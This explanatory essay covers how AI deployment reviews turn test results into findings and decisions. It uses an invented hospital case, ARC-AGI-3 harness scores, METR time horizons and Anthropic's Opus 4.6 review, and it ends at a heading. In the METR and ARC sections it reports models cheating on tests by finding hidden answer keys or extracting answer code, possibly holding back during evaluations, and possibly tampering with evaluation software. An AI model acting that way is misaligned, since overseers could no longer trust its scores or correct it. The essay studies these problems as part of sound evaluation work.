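# Technical Evidence and Professional Judgment in AI Deployment Decisions

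## What a readiness review decides, and on what

Before an AI system goes into use, someone has to decide whether it is ready. A language model's developer decides whether to offer it to the public, and a bank or hospital decides whether to use a product built on that model with its own customers or patients. The process has several names (deployment review, release decision, authorisation, go/no-go), but the work is much the same. People collect test results and other material about the system, draw conclusions about how it will behave in use, and present those conclusions to someone with the authority to release the system, hold it back, or release it under conditions.

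Evaluators learn from a test how the system behaved in that test. A decision to release the system also requires an assumption about real use and a judgment about how much harm would be tolerable and for what benefit. Most of the material in a readiness review is technical, and a good test result can be mistaken for an answer to the whole question. Auditors and safety engineers faced this problem long before AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

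### An invented hospital

The following case and its numbers are invented. A hospital wants an AI assistant to draft the medication instructions that patients take home at discharge. These tell patients which drugs to take, at what dose and how often, and which of their old drugs to stop. Evaluators ran the assistant on 600 test cases and found no serious error. The hospital's board watched five demonstrations, all successful. The hospital plans to use it for 40,000 discharges a year, with a pharmacist checking each draft. Is the assistant ready for this use?

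### Four kinds of statement

People arguing over that question will make statements of four different kinds, often in the same breath.

| Kind of statement | An example about the invented hospital's assistant | Who usually makes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | "We ran the assistant on 600 test cases and found no serious error." | Evaluator |
| Finding | "In everyday use, with a pharmacist checking each draft, the assistant will rarely cause a patient serious harm." | Reviewer |
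| Rating | "Risk of serious medication error: low." | Reviewer |
| Readiness decision | "The hospital will use the assistant at discharge, on condition that a pharmacist checks each draft." | Accountable decision-maker |

Evidence is what someone observed under stated conditions and recorded in a form that another competent party could check. A finding is a claim about the system in use that a reviewer infers from the evidence and from assumptions. In the invented hospital, the reviewer assumes, among other things, that the 600 cases resemble the patients who will go home and that pharmacists will catch most of the assistant's errors. A rating is a label or number that places a finding on a scale. A readiness decision is a choice to release the system, release it under conditions, or hold it back, and the person who makes it is accountable for it.

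It is practical to keep the evidence, the finding, the rating and the decision separate because people dispute them in different ways. Someone who doubts the evidence can ask for the 600 drafts and mark them again. Someone who doubts the finding has to challenge an assumption, for instance by pointing out that hardly any of the test patients had failing kidneys, if that is so. Someone who objects to the rating may disagree only about where "low" ends and "moderate" begins. A person could accept all three and still oppose the decision because the hospital has enough pharmacists to write the instructions by hand and gains little from the assistant, an objection that no one could refute with the test data.

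The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. A finding of "no serious error" depends on someone's judgment about which errors are serious. Pharmacists might disagree, for example, about whether it is serious for a draft to put a sleeping tablet in the morning column. The finding still counts as evidence as long as the evaluators write down the definition they used, so that another pharmacist can apply it to the same drafts and check the count.

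Auditors who inspect an organisation's management procedures work with a similar ladder. ERA, the European Union's railway agency, reproduces the definitions that the standards body ISO published in 2018. Evidence, according to ERA's *Audit evidence*, consists of records, statements of fact or other information that is both relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. Findings, in ERA's *Audit findings*, are the results of evaluating that evidence against the criteria, and ERA's *Audit conclusion* reserves that term for the outcome of the audit once the auditor has considered its objectives and all the findings. (ISO replaced the 2018 edition in May 2026 with ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), chiefly to expand the guidance on remote auditing.)

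A finding about an AI system before release relies much more on assumptions than an auditor's finding does. An auditor typically compares a record with a written requirement and might find, for example, that a required signature is missing. The pre-release finding is closer to a forecast, because it concerns patients who have not yet been discharged and pharmacists who have not yet grown used to the tool.

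AI developers make a comparable division, at least in their written policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the developer of the Claude models handles catastrophic risks. It has one list headed factual information, which includes test results and safeguards, and another headed risk analyses, which includes the risk that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. The sorting is imperfect, because Anthropic puts the discussion of how effective its safeguards are under factual information, although a claim that a safeguard will hold up in use is clearly a finding.

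The work is divided along the same lines. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), from the US standards agency NIST, sets out a similar process for authorising computer systems. The assessment reports go into a package, and a senior official must then determine whether the security and privacy risk is acceptable. NIST lists that determination and the approval or denial of the system as separate outcomes. In a small organisation, one person may do the testing, reviewing and deciding, but that person still makes four kinds of statement and has even more reason to label them.

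### Professional judgment

At several points in such a review, the evidence and the rules leave more than one answer open. Professional judgment is the reasoned conclusion a qualified person reaches in such cases. If the invented hospital had a rule that any serious error in testing stops the release, and the evaluators had found such an error, nobody would need judgment to apply the rule.

Financial auditors have had to define professional judgment because their standards require them to exercise it. The International Federation of Accountants' (IFAC) *International Standard on Auditing 200* defines it as applying relevant training, knowledge and experience, within professional standards, to make informed decisions about what to do. Auditors use this judgment to decide whether they have enough evidence and whether it is good enough. The standard treats quantity and quality as separate measures,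 and warns that more evidence may not make up for poor evidence. It also classes the assessment of risk as a matter of judgment "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". Deciding whether 600 cases are enough for the invented hospital, and whether they are the right 600, requires the same kind of judgment.

A judgment, unlike a guess, is based on training, experience and the facts of the case. *Documenting significant professional judgements in an ISA (UK) audit*, guidance from ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, compares the auditor to a doctor, who could not judge which treatment suits a disease without training and practical experience. Guesses are sometimes right, so a good outcome does not show that someone exercised judgment. IFAC would have people evaluate a judgment by asking whether it applied the profession's principles competently and fitted the facts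 known up to the date of the auditor's report. A judgment can meet that standard and still turn out badly.

Personal preference is harder to spot, because qualified people have preferences too. A pharmacist on the hypothetical hospital's review panel may simply dislike instructions written by software, and she could go on disliking them whatever a trial showed. But if she concludes that tired colleagues will skim the drafts because they are so long, others can test that claim, and she should give it up if a trial shows that colleagues read every line.

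Bare discretion is the authority to choose without owing anyone a reason. The chair of the invented hospital's board might have the power to approve the assistant because the five demonstrations impressed her. The approval would take effect and might be the right call, but her office alone would not make it a professional judgment. IFAC does not allow auditors to invoke professional judgment to justify a decision that the facts or sufficient evidence do not otherwise support. It also requires them to document their significant judgments well enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand them.

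The weak point in applying the auditors' notion to AI evaluation is the word "qualified", because auditing has settled standards and recognised training, and AI evaluation has much less of either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of unsolved problems in managing the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems, finds little consensus on the protocols or scope of external evaluations, or on how evaluators should disclose results. Anthropic, explaining its plans for outside review of its own risk reports, concedes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the practice and calls it an experiment. In the invented hospital, there is the further difficulty that the person who understands drug interactions is probably not the person who understands language models. *Professional Judgment*, from the US Government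 Accountability Office, offers a workable answer. It has government auditors consider whether the team's collective experience, training and knowledge are sufficient for the subject, so a panel can be qualified even if no member would be alone.

### What a model can do, and whether a deployment is ready

A readiness decision is about a deployment, meaning a particular system in a particular setting, with particular users and safeguards. Much of the public discussion of AI is instead about capability, such as which model scores highest and what each can now do. If the invented hospital removed the pharmacist, its assistant would be as capable as before, but the case for using it would change completely.

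*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) gives two arguments for attaching permission to a specific use and never to a model in general. One is that capability is uneven across tasks that look alike. The paper cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who studied consultants working with and without AI. The AI improved both speed and quality on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Anyone who had seen only the first results would have wrongly expected the AI to help with the managerial task too.

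Konrad and colleagues' second argument is about institutions. A surgeon has authority over a defined scope of work, other people monitor her outcomes, she is liable for malpractice, and there is a procedure for withdrawing her licence. Nobody inspects her thought processes to license her, and exam results alone are not enough. Konrad and colleagues want the equivalent for AI: a defined domain, outputs that someone independent can check, monitoring after release, a named party who answers for the system, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for switching it off. A high test score provides none of these. They say medicine itself falls short on monitoring, citing a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, of which only 62 had documents containing a prospective study for surveillance after release.

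*The Open-Box Fallacy* is a position paper, and its proposed six-part list still needs validation, but its central distinction does not depend on the list. From that distinction, Konrad and colleagues draw the useful conclusion that meeting the required standard allows an institution to consider deployment but does not oblige it to deploy.

One objection is that a general-purpose model has no particular use to attach permission to. Konrad and colleagues reply that each organisation that builds the model into its work takes on the duty to verify that use. This reply is convincing for the invented hospital, but less so when a member of the public misuses a chatbot directly. With no hospital or bank in between, the safeguard has to be the developer's own release decision. Capability can count against release in that decision. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could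 significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. A higher score on a test of that ability is a reason for concern, and the developer then has to show that its safeguards are strong enough. The same model can therefore go through two readiness decisions, one by the company that offers it and one by the hospital that adopts it, and approval in the first does not settle the second.

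### The documents on the table

Three kinds of document from AI developers recur in these reviews. The earliest is the *safety framework*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes these frameworks as protocols by which leading AI companies aim to keep the risks of developing and deploying their models at an acceptable level. METR introduced the idea in 2023 and had counted twelve published frameworks by March 2025. A framework contains plans and commitments but does not report how any given model performed.

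A developer publishes a *system card* alongside a model to describe the tests run on it, their results and the safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, an addendum for an incremental update, has sections on biological risk, autonomy, cyber evaluations and third-party assessments. System cards contain mostly evidence, with findings mixed in.

A *risk report*, in Anthropic's usage, goes further and uses the evidence to argue how high the overall risk is and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, so a new model is normally released with a system card but no new risk report. Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A hospital buying a product built on one of these models may receive any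 of these documents from its supplier, but none will have been written with the hospital's own patients or pharmacists in mind.

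## What test results and demonstrations can show

One genuine success is enough to show that a system can do something. For example, one correct set of instructions for a patient on nine drugs shows that the invented hospital's assistant can write them. No number of successes shows that the assistant will not fail, because that claim covers every future patient, including kinds of patient not covered by the tests. Similarly, a single doubled dose proves that the assistant can make an error that 600 correct doses could not rule out.

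People can watch a program perform flawlessly and learn nothing about what an AI can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes puzzle tests for AI, released a program alongside its ARC-AGI-3 test that scores 100% on all the public puzzles. As the foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the program replays human players' moves.

Demonstrations have a related weakness, since the person giving one usually chooses the cases and may have rehearsed twenty and kept the best five. The hypothetical hospital's board can conclude from its five demonstrations that the assistant sometimes works. To judge whether it works often enough, the board would need to know its success rate.

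### How much a clean run rules out

Suppose the assistant makes a serious error in a fraction p of its drafts. The chance that one draft is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent drafts are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

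If the true failure rate were higher than this value of p, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one error. So p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients.

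The table below gives the numbers for the invented hospital, which has 40,000 discharges a year. The rows for 60 and 6,000 cases are for comparison.

| Clean cases | Exact upper bound | 3/n | Serious errors a year at the exact bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (the demonstrations) | 45% | 60% (too few cases for the shortcut) | about 18,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | about 1,950 |
| 600 (the test) | 0.5% | 0.5% | about 200 |
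| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% | about 20 |

These are errors in drafts that a pharmacist has not yet reviewed. The demonstrations rule out very little, since an assistant that made a serious error for one patient in ten would still have a 59% chance of completing five demonstrations without one.

The bound is roughly the highest error rate consistent with the test result, but people easily misread it as a forecast. If the assistant's true rate were one serious error in 10,000 drafts, or four a year, it would get through the 600 cases without a serious error about 94% of the time. A rate of 200 a year is only just consistent with the same result. Eypasch and colleagues applied the formula to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000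 to 12 in 100. A small series gives a high bound however skilled the surgeons are, so the series with the highest bound was not necessarily the most dangerous.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that decision-makers who combine several such bounds compound the pessimism in each. If the invented hospital multiplied an upper bound on the assistant's errors by an upper bound on the share that pharmacists miss, the product would be more pessimistic than its "95%" label suggests.

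The alternative is to start with a prior, a statement of how likely each error rate seemed before the test, and update it with the 600 cases. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for this approach on the ground that it is better to be candid than conservative. It also warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results. For the invented hospital, a prior that treats every error rate as equally likely gives an expected 66 serious errors a year, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 33. A prior based on the record of similar assistants would be better than either, but someone would have to judge which assistants are similar. The upper bound doesn't require this judgment, which is a good reason to report it first.

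### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent and drawn from real use, that the system does not change, and that the scoring is correct. Any of these assumptions can fail even when everyone acts in good faith.

Suppose the invented hospital's evaluators wrote 60 patient histories and made ten versions of each by changing names and ages. An assistant that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other nine, so the test provides closer to 60 cases' worth of evidence than 600, and the bound rises towards 4.9%. METR has found similar consistency in AI models by running each one six times on every task in its software suite. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time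 on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a case shows whether a model is erratic on that case but provides little information about its performance on others.

Test cases also tend to be tidier than real work. In the invented hospital, a tidy case would be a patient with a complete, typed medication list, and a messy one would be a patient who brings a bag of half-empty boxes and cannot remember which medicine the cardiologist stopped. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and METR found that AI agents did worse on its messier ones. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, since a narrower set could miss the kind of task the AI fails at in actual use. The rule of three gives the same number, because 3/300 is 1%.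 In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research work.

Because the expected count of serious errors is so low, a single scoring mistake can change the result substantially. If the evaluators overlooked one serious error among the 600 drafts, the true upper bound is nearly 0.8%, or about 315 errors a year. Human markers get tired, and AI models sometimes exploit the marking. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measures how often models take shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok. Measured rates also vary between evaluators. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*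 reports that the security company Gray Swan, using a different set of scenarios, measured 4.1% for the same Claude model and between 0.8% and 62.8% for others. The hospital's assistant could get marks it had not earned if the evaluators tested it on old discharges and left the original pharmacist's instructions in the record.

The remaining assumption, an unchanged system, sounds like the easiest to check. The recent history of ARC-AGI-3 suggests otherwise.

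### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize scores efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, it divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, caps the ratio at 1.15 and squares it. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 earns (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more than early ones. The final score is the average over all the games.

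These scoring rules reflect choices. ARC Prize squares the ratio of human to AI actions, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25% for the level instead of 50%. The human baseline comes from ten members of the public per game, and ARC Prize uses a middling performer among those who finished each level, though it could have used the best.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses, the software that passes a model its task and carries out its replies. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to carry Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long history instead of losing it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on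 ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores, which ARC Prize published on the same day. The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize regards the harnesses as measuring different things. One measures how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, and the other measures how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. Both seem worth knowing, and neither score is wrong.

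The gap comes from differences in *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when staff changed both behaviors. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point the same way.

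Elicitation can also add human know-how that is easy to mistake for the model's own ability. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

Weak elicitation does the most harm when people rely on a low score as evidence of safety. A finding that a model cannot help someone build a weapon means little unless the testers tried as hard as a determined user would. The invented hospital, by contrast, needs to test the assistant with the settings its pharmacists will have. A mediocre score from the version on the ward would be more useful to it than an excellent score from a setup that the supplier's engineers tuned by hand. If the supplier later changes how the assistant carries a patient's history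 from one step to the next, which might seem a minor change, the results from the 600 cases will describe a system the hospital no longer uses.

### When a test runs out

A test is *saturated* when systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart or rules anything out. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI itself presents Astra's 99.9% score as the ceiling of what ARC-AGI-3 can measure, so a much better model could not score visibly higher.

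A saturated test still shows that the model can do the tasks in the test. ARC Prize considers Astra a real advance but does not claim that it has human-level general intelligence, because the games it was tested on have fixed rules and closed goals, which real life often lacks. Saturation is a bigger problem for tests that developers use to show that a model falls short of some dangerous ability. Once models pass such a test, it can no longer support that claim, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6.

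METR faced a different limit, a shortage of long tasks. It had expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026), but only five of those were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

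*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that that update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the results useful. Tasks like this allow the test to measure more capable models, but they also make the score depend directly on expert judgment. A program can check whether code runs, but only a person with some expertise can say whether an evaluation is worth having.

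### Three time horizons for one model

METR's *time horizon* measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, not how long the AI can work alone.

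Time horizon estimates are imprecise even without cheating. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cheating was a worse problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. METR's report on Sol (METR, 2026) treats behaviour as cheating if it raises the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

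| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting the attempts as failures measures what the model achieves within the rules, but gives no credit for tasks that Sol might have solved honestly. Counting them as successes measures how far the model can get by any means, which might interest someone worried about AI systems getting around their checks but is no use to someone who needs the work done. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so this option is not neutral. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

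METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still found that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this finding on evidence from outside the time-horizon test, namely other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR also observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and then even cases copied from real use no longer represent real use. In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already raised the possibility that capable models might hold back in evaluations. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR says it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to evade detection. The formula for the upper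 bound does not account for this possibility, since every clean case lowers the bound.

### If every number contains choices

In these cases, people chose to square the efficiency ratio and to fail Sol for cheating, and they chose whether Astra kept its reasoning. Other equally defensible choices would have produced different numbers. A sceptic could reasonably argue that a test score is therefore itself a judgment, that evidence and judgment cannot be separated, and that calling the score "evidence" only shields it from criticism.

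The sceptic is right about the choices. Neither of Astra's two scores is more real than the other. But one can reply that choices testers make beforehand, disclose and let others repeat are different from conclusions people draw after seeing the results. A tester who has committed to a scoring rule cannot later pick the one that makes the result look better. This reply still has to be checked against the two cases.

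The record on fixing choices beforehand is mixed. METR's standard method already counted cheating as failure, and of the three figures, only 11.3 hours follows that rule. But the rule did not settle which runs were cheating. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide after looking at them. METR also declined to endorse the figure its rule produced. ARC Prize's April paper excluded harnesses from official scores, but in September ARC Prize changed the rule and announced that it would report results both with and without them from then on. The change was probably an improvement, but the 99.9% came from a condition that the original plan had excluded.

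ARC Prize labelled each score with the harness used, but that information was lost as the results spread. The comparison that circulated was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison without the caveat. METR's disclosure was limited in a different way, because its agreement with OpenAI gave the company's communications and legal team approval over the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

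The reply is strongest when others can repeat the analysis. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. In November 2026, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, while their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is one outsider's work, with code written mostly by AI, and it leaves a possible bias untested for lack of data. Even so, it is more useful than the general complaint that evidence contains judgment, because it shows which results depend on analytical choices and by how much.

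ARC Prize publishes enough for outsiders to make a limited check. Its testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but the Astra runs ARC Prize lists cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, and anyone can ask about the mismatch. Outsiders cannot rerun the private games, because ARC Prize has to keep them secret to stop developers from training on them.

The distinction still holds, but the sceptic's argument changes what should count as evidence. "Astra scored 62.7%" is incomplete. An enthusiast and a doubter can both accept that "Astra scored 62.7% in a single run at maximum reasoning effort with the Standard harness" and still disagree about how intelligent the model is. Running the test again would not end that disagreement. Even a test that is planned in advance, fully disclosed and perfectly repeatable can measure the wrong thing.

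The 600 cases in the hypothetical hospital can meet this standard if the evaluators chose them and defined "serious error" before the first run, recorded the assistant's version and settings, and kept the drafts for another pharmacist to mark. The five demonstrations could meet it too. But if nobody recorded who picked the patients or how many rehearsals took place, the board knows only that the assistant succeeded five times, not how many times it was tried.

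## How a test result becomes a finding about risk

The invented hospital's evaluators found no serious errors in 600 test cases, so they can put an upper bound of 0.5% on the assistant's rate of serious errors. That bound applies to the assistant's drafts, which a pharmacist checks before patients receive their instructions. A claim about patients therefore also depends on how many of the assistant's errors the pharmacists catch. A premise about how many they catch is a *bridging assumption*, which is an assumption a reviewer needs to get from a test result to a claim about real use.

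The arithmetic is short:

rate of serious errors reaching patients = rate in drafts × (1 − share that pharmacists catch)

If pharmacists catch 90% of serious errors, the bound falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, or 20 errors a year across 40,000 discharges. If they catch 50%, it falls only to 0.25%, or 100 a year, even though the evidence about the assistant is the same. To reach 0.05% with the lower catch rate, the evaluators would need 3,000 clean cases instead of 600.

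No test of the assistant measured the catch rate. A reviewer who writes down 90% probably took the figure from experience of pharmacists checking one another's work, which may not apply here. The invented hospital's pharmacists would read about 110 drafts a day between them, almost all correct, and people who rarely find a mistake may stop looking hard. A missing drug is also harder to notice than a doubled dose, because it doesn't appear on the page.

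The invented hospital could measure the catch rate by planting errors in some drafts before the pharmacists see them. If the pharmacists caught 45 of 50, the estimate would be 90%, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 97%. At the 0.5% bound, between 7 and 44 serious errors would reach patients each year. The reviewer would still have to assume that the planted errors resemble the assistant's own and that pharmacists check as carefully in an ordinary week as during a trial, but these assumptions are smaller than a guess at the catch rate and easier to argue about.

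Not every error leads to harm. The patient may notice that a familiar tablet is missing from the list, or the family doctor may correct the mistake. A reviewer who counts every error as an injury therefore overstates the risk, but relying on somebody to notice may understate it.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing researcher

The gap between test result and finding about risk was much wider when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company wanted to know whether the model could do AI research by itself, because automated research might speed up AI progress until the company's methods of assessing risk no longer worked. A model would cross Anthropic's threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

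The tests for this threshold could rule out the ability but not confirm it, because a model that fails at tasks a junior researcher can do cannot replace one, while a model that passes might still be unable to do the rest of the job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports a score of 0.6124 on one suite of research tasks. Anthropic would have ruled the ability out if the score had been below 0.6. In another test, the model sped up a piece of code 427-fold with an experimental harness and 190-fold with the standard one. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model fell short on a few tasks, including the hardest version of a forecasting problem, but Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests were saturated.

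The finding therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether there was more than a 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It included people from general research and infrastructure because heavy users of the model might do work that is unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

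Eleven of the 16 first answered that a replacement was unlikely. Three thought it likely with the improvements, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic directly contacted the five who had put the model at or above the threshold. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 of 16.

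Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February omits the participants' first answers. Its table of evidence includes only the final result, that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic then finds that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low.

To get from 16 answers to that finding, Anthropic had to assume that its staff could forecast this accurately and that a chance below 50% was low enough. It also had to assume that AI research would be automated no later than other dangerous fields, so that a model unable to automate AI research could not automate those fields. Finally, it had to assume that a model that cannot fully automate research cannot speed it up dangerously. Anthropic also mentions the risk that Opus 4.6 tampered with the tests, since staff had used it extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic judged this risk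 insignificant, partly because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model.

Besides voting, the staff surveyed described particular weaknesses in the model, such as its inability to manage a week of ambiguous work by itself or to weigh the organisation's priorities. Anthropic had also looked at real tasks inside the company and found that the model failed a significant number that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. I think these descriptions are better evidence than the vote count, because someone can check whether the next model has the same weaknesses.

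Anthropic called the case that the model was below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said that the margin was unclear. As a precaution, it prepared a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

### METR's three scores

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) scores each major claim in that section separately for *analytical rigor* (whether the reasoning supports the claim), *adequacy of information* (whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly) and *agreement* (whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence in the report or from anywhere else). Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and other unpublished material.

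| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
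| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic grows less confident, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

The second row contains the bridging assumption. METR agreed that the model could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but was uncertain whether the first claim established the second. If an AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously. METR also thought that AI research is probably a good early proxy for other fields, but wanted an explicit argument for this, which Anthropic had not given.

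METR's first objection to the survey is that its lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered too wide a range. Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 0.1% would have chosen the same answer. A larger survey would not have solved this, because even if 1,600 people had chosen that answer, their estimates could still have been anywhere below 50%.

The small sample is a separate problem, which METR rated as minor. By the formula for clean runs, 0 out of 16 is compatible with up to 17% of the staff believing the opposite. The formula also assumes a random sample, which Anthropic did not draw. Even a perfect count of opinions would be only indirect evidence about the model. The staff work at the same company and see much of the same information, so they could easily all be wrong together.

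The wording may have nudged people towards a low answer. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and the table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic then followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk. If any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question and given too low an answer, the follow-up would have missed it. METR had seen only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It was more doubtful that staff can judge such things at all, because its own randomized trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

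METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model doing so. Although the unpublished material helped, METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion without this other evidence.

The rigor column looks better than it might because METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with the key conclusion. An argument with a serious flaw can therefore avoid the worst score when the reviewer knows from other sources that the conclusion is right. So although the three scores are separate, the first depends partly on the third. METR says that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have marked some issues critical if the answers had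 not been good enough.

### The missing answer and the veto

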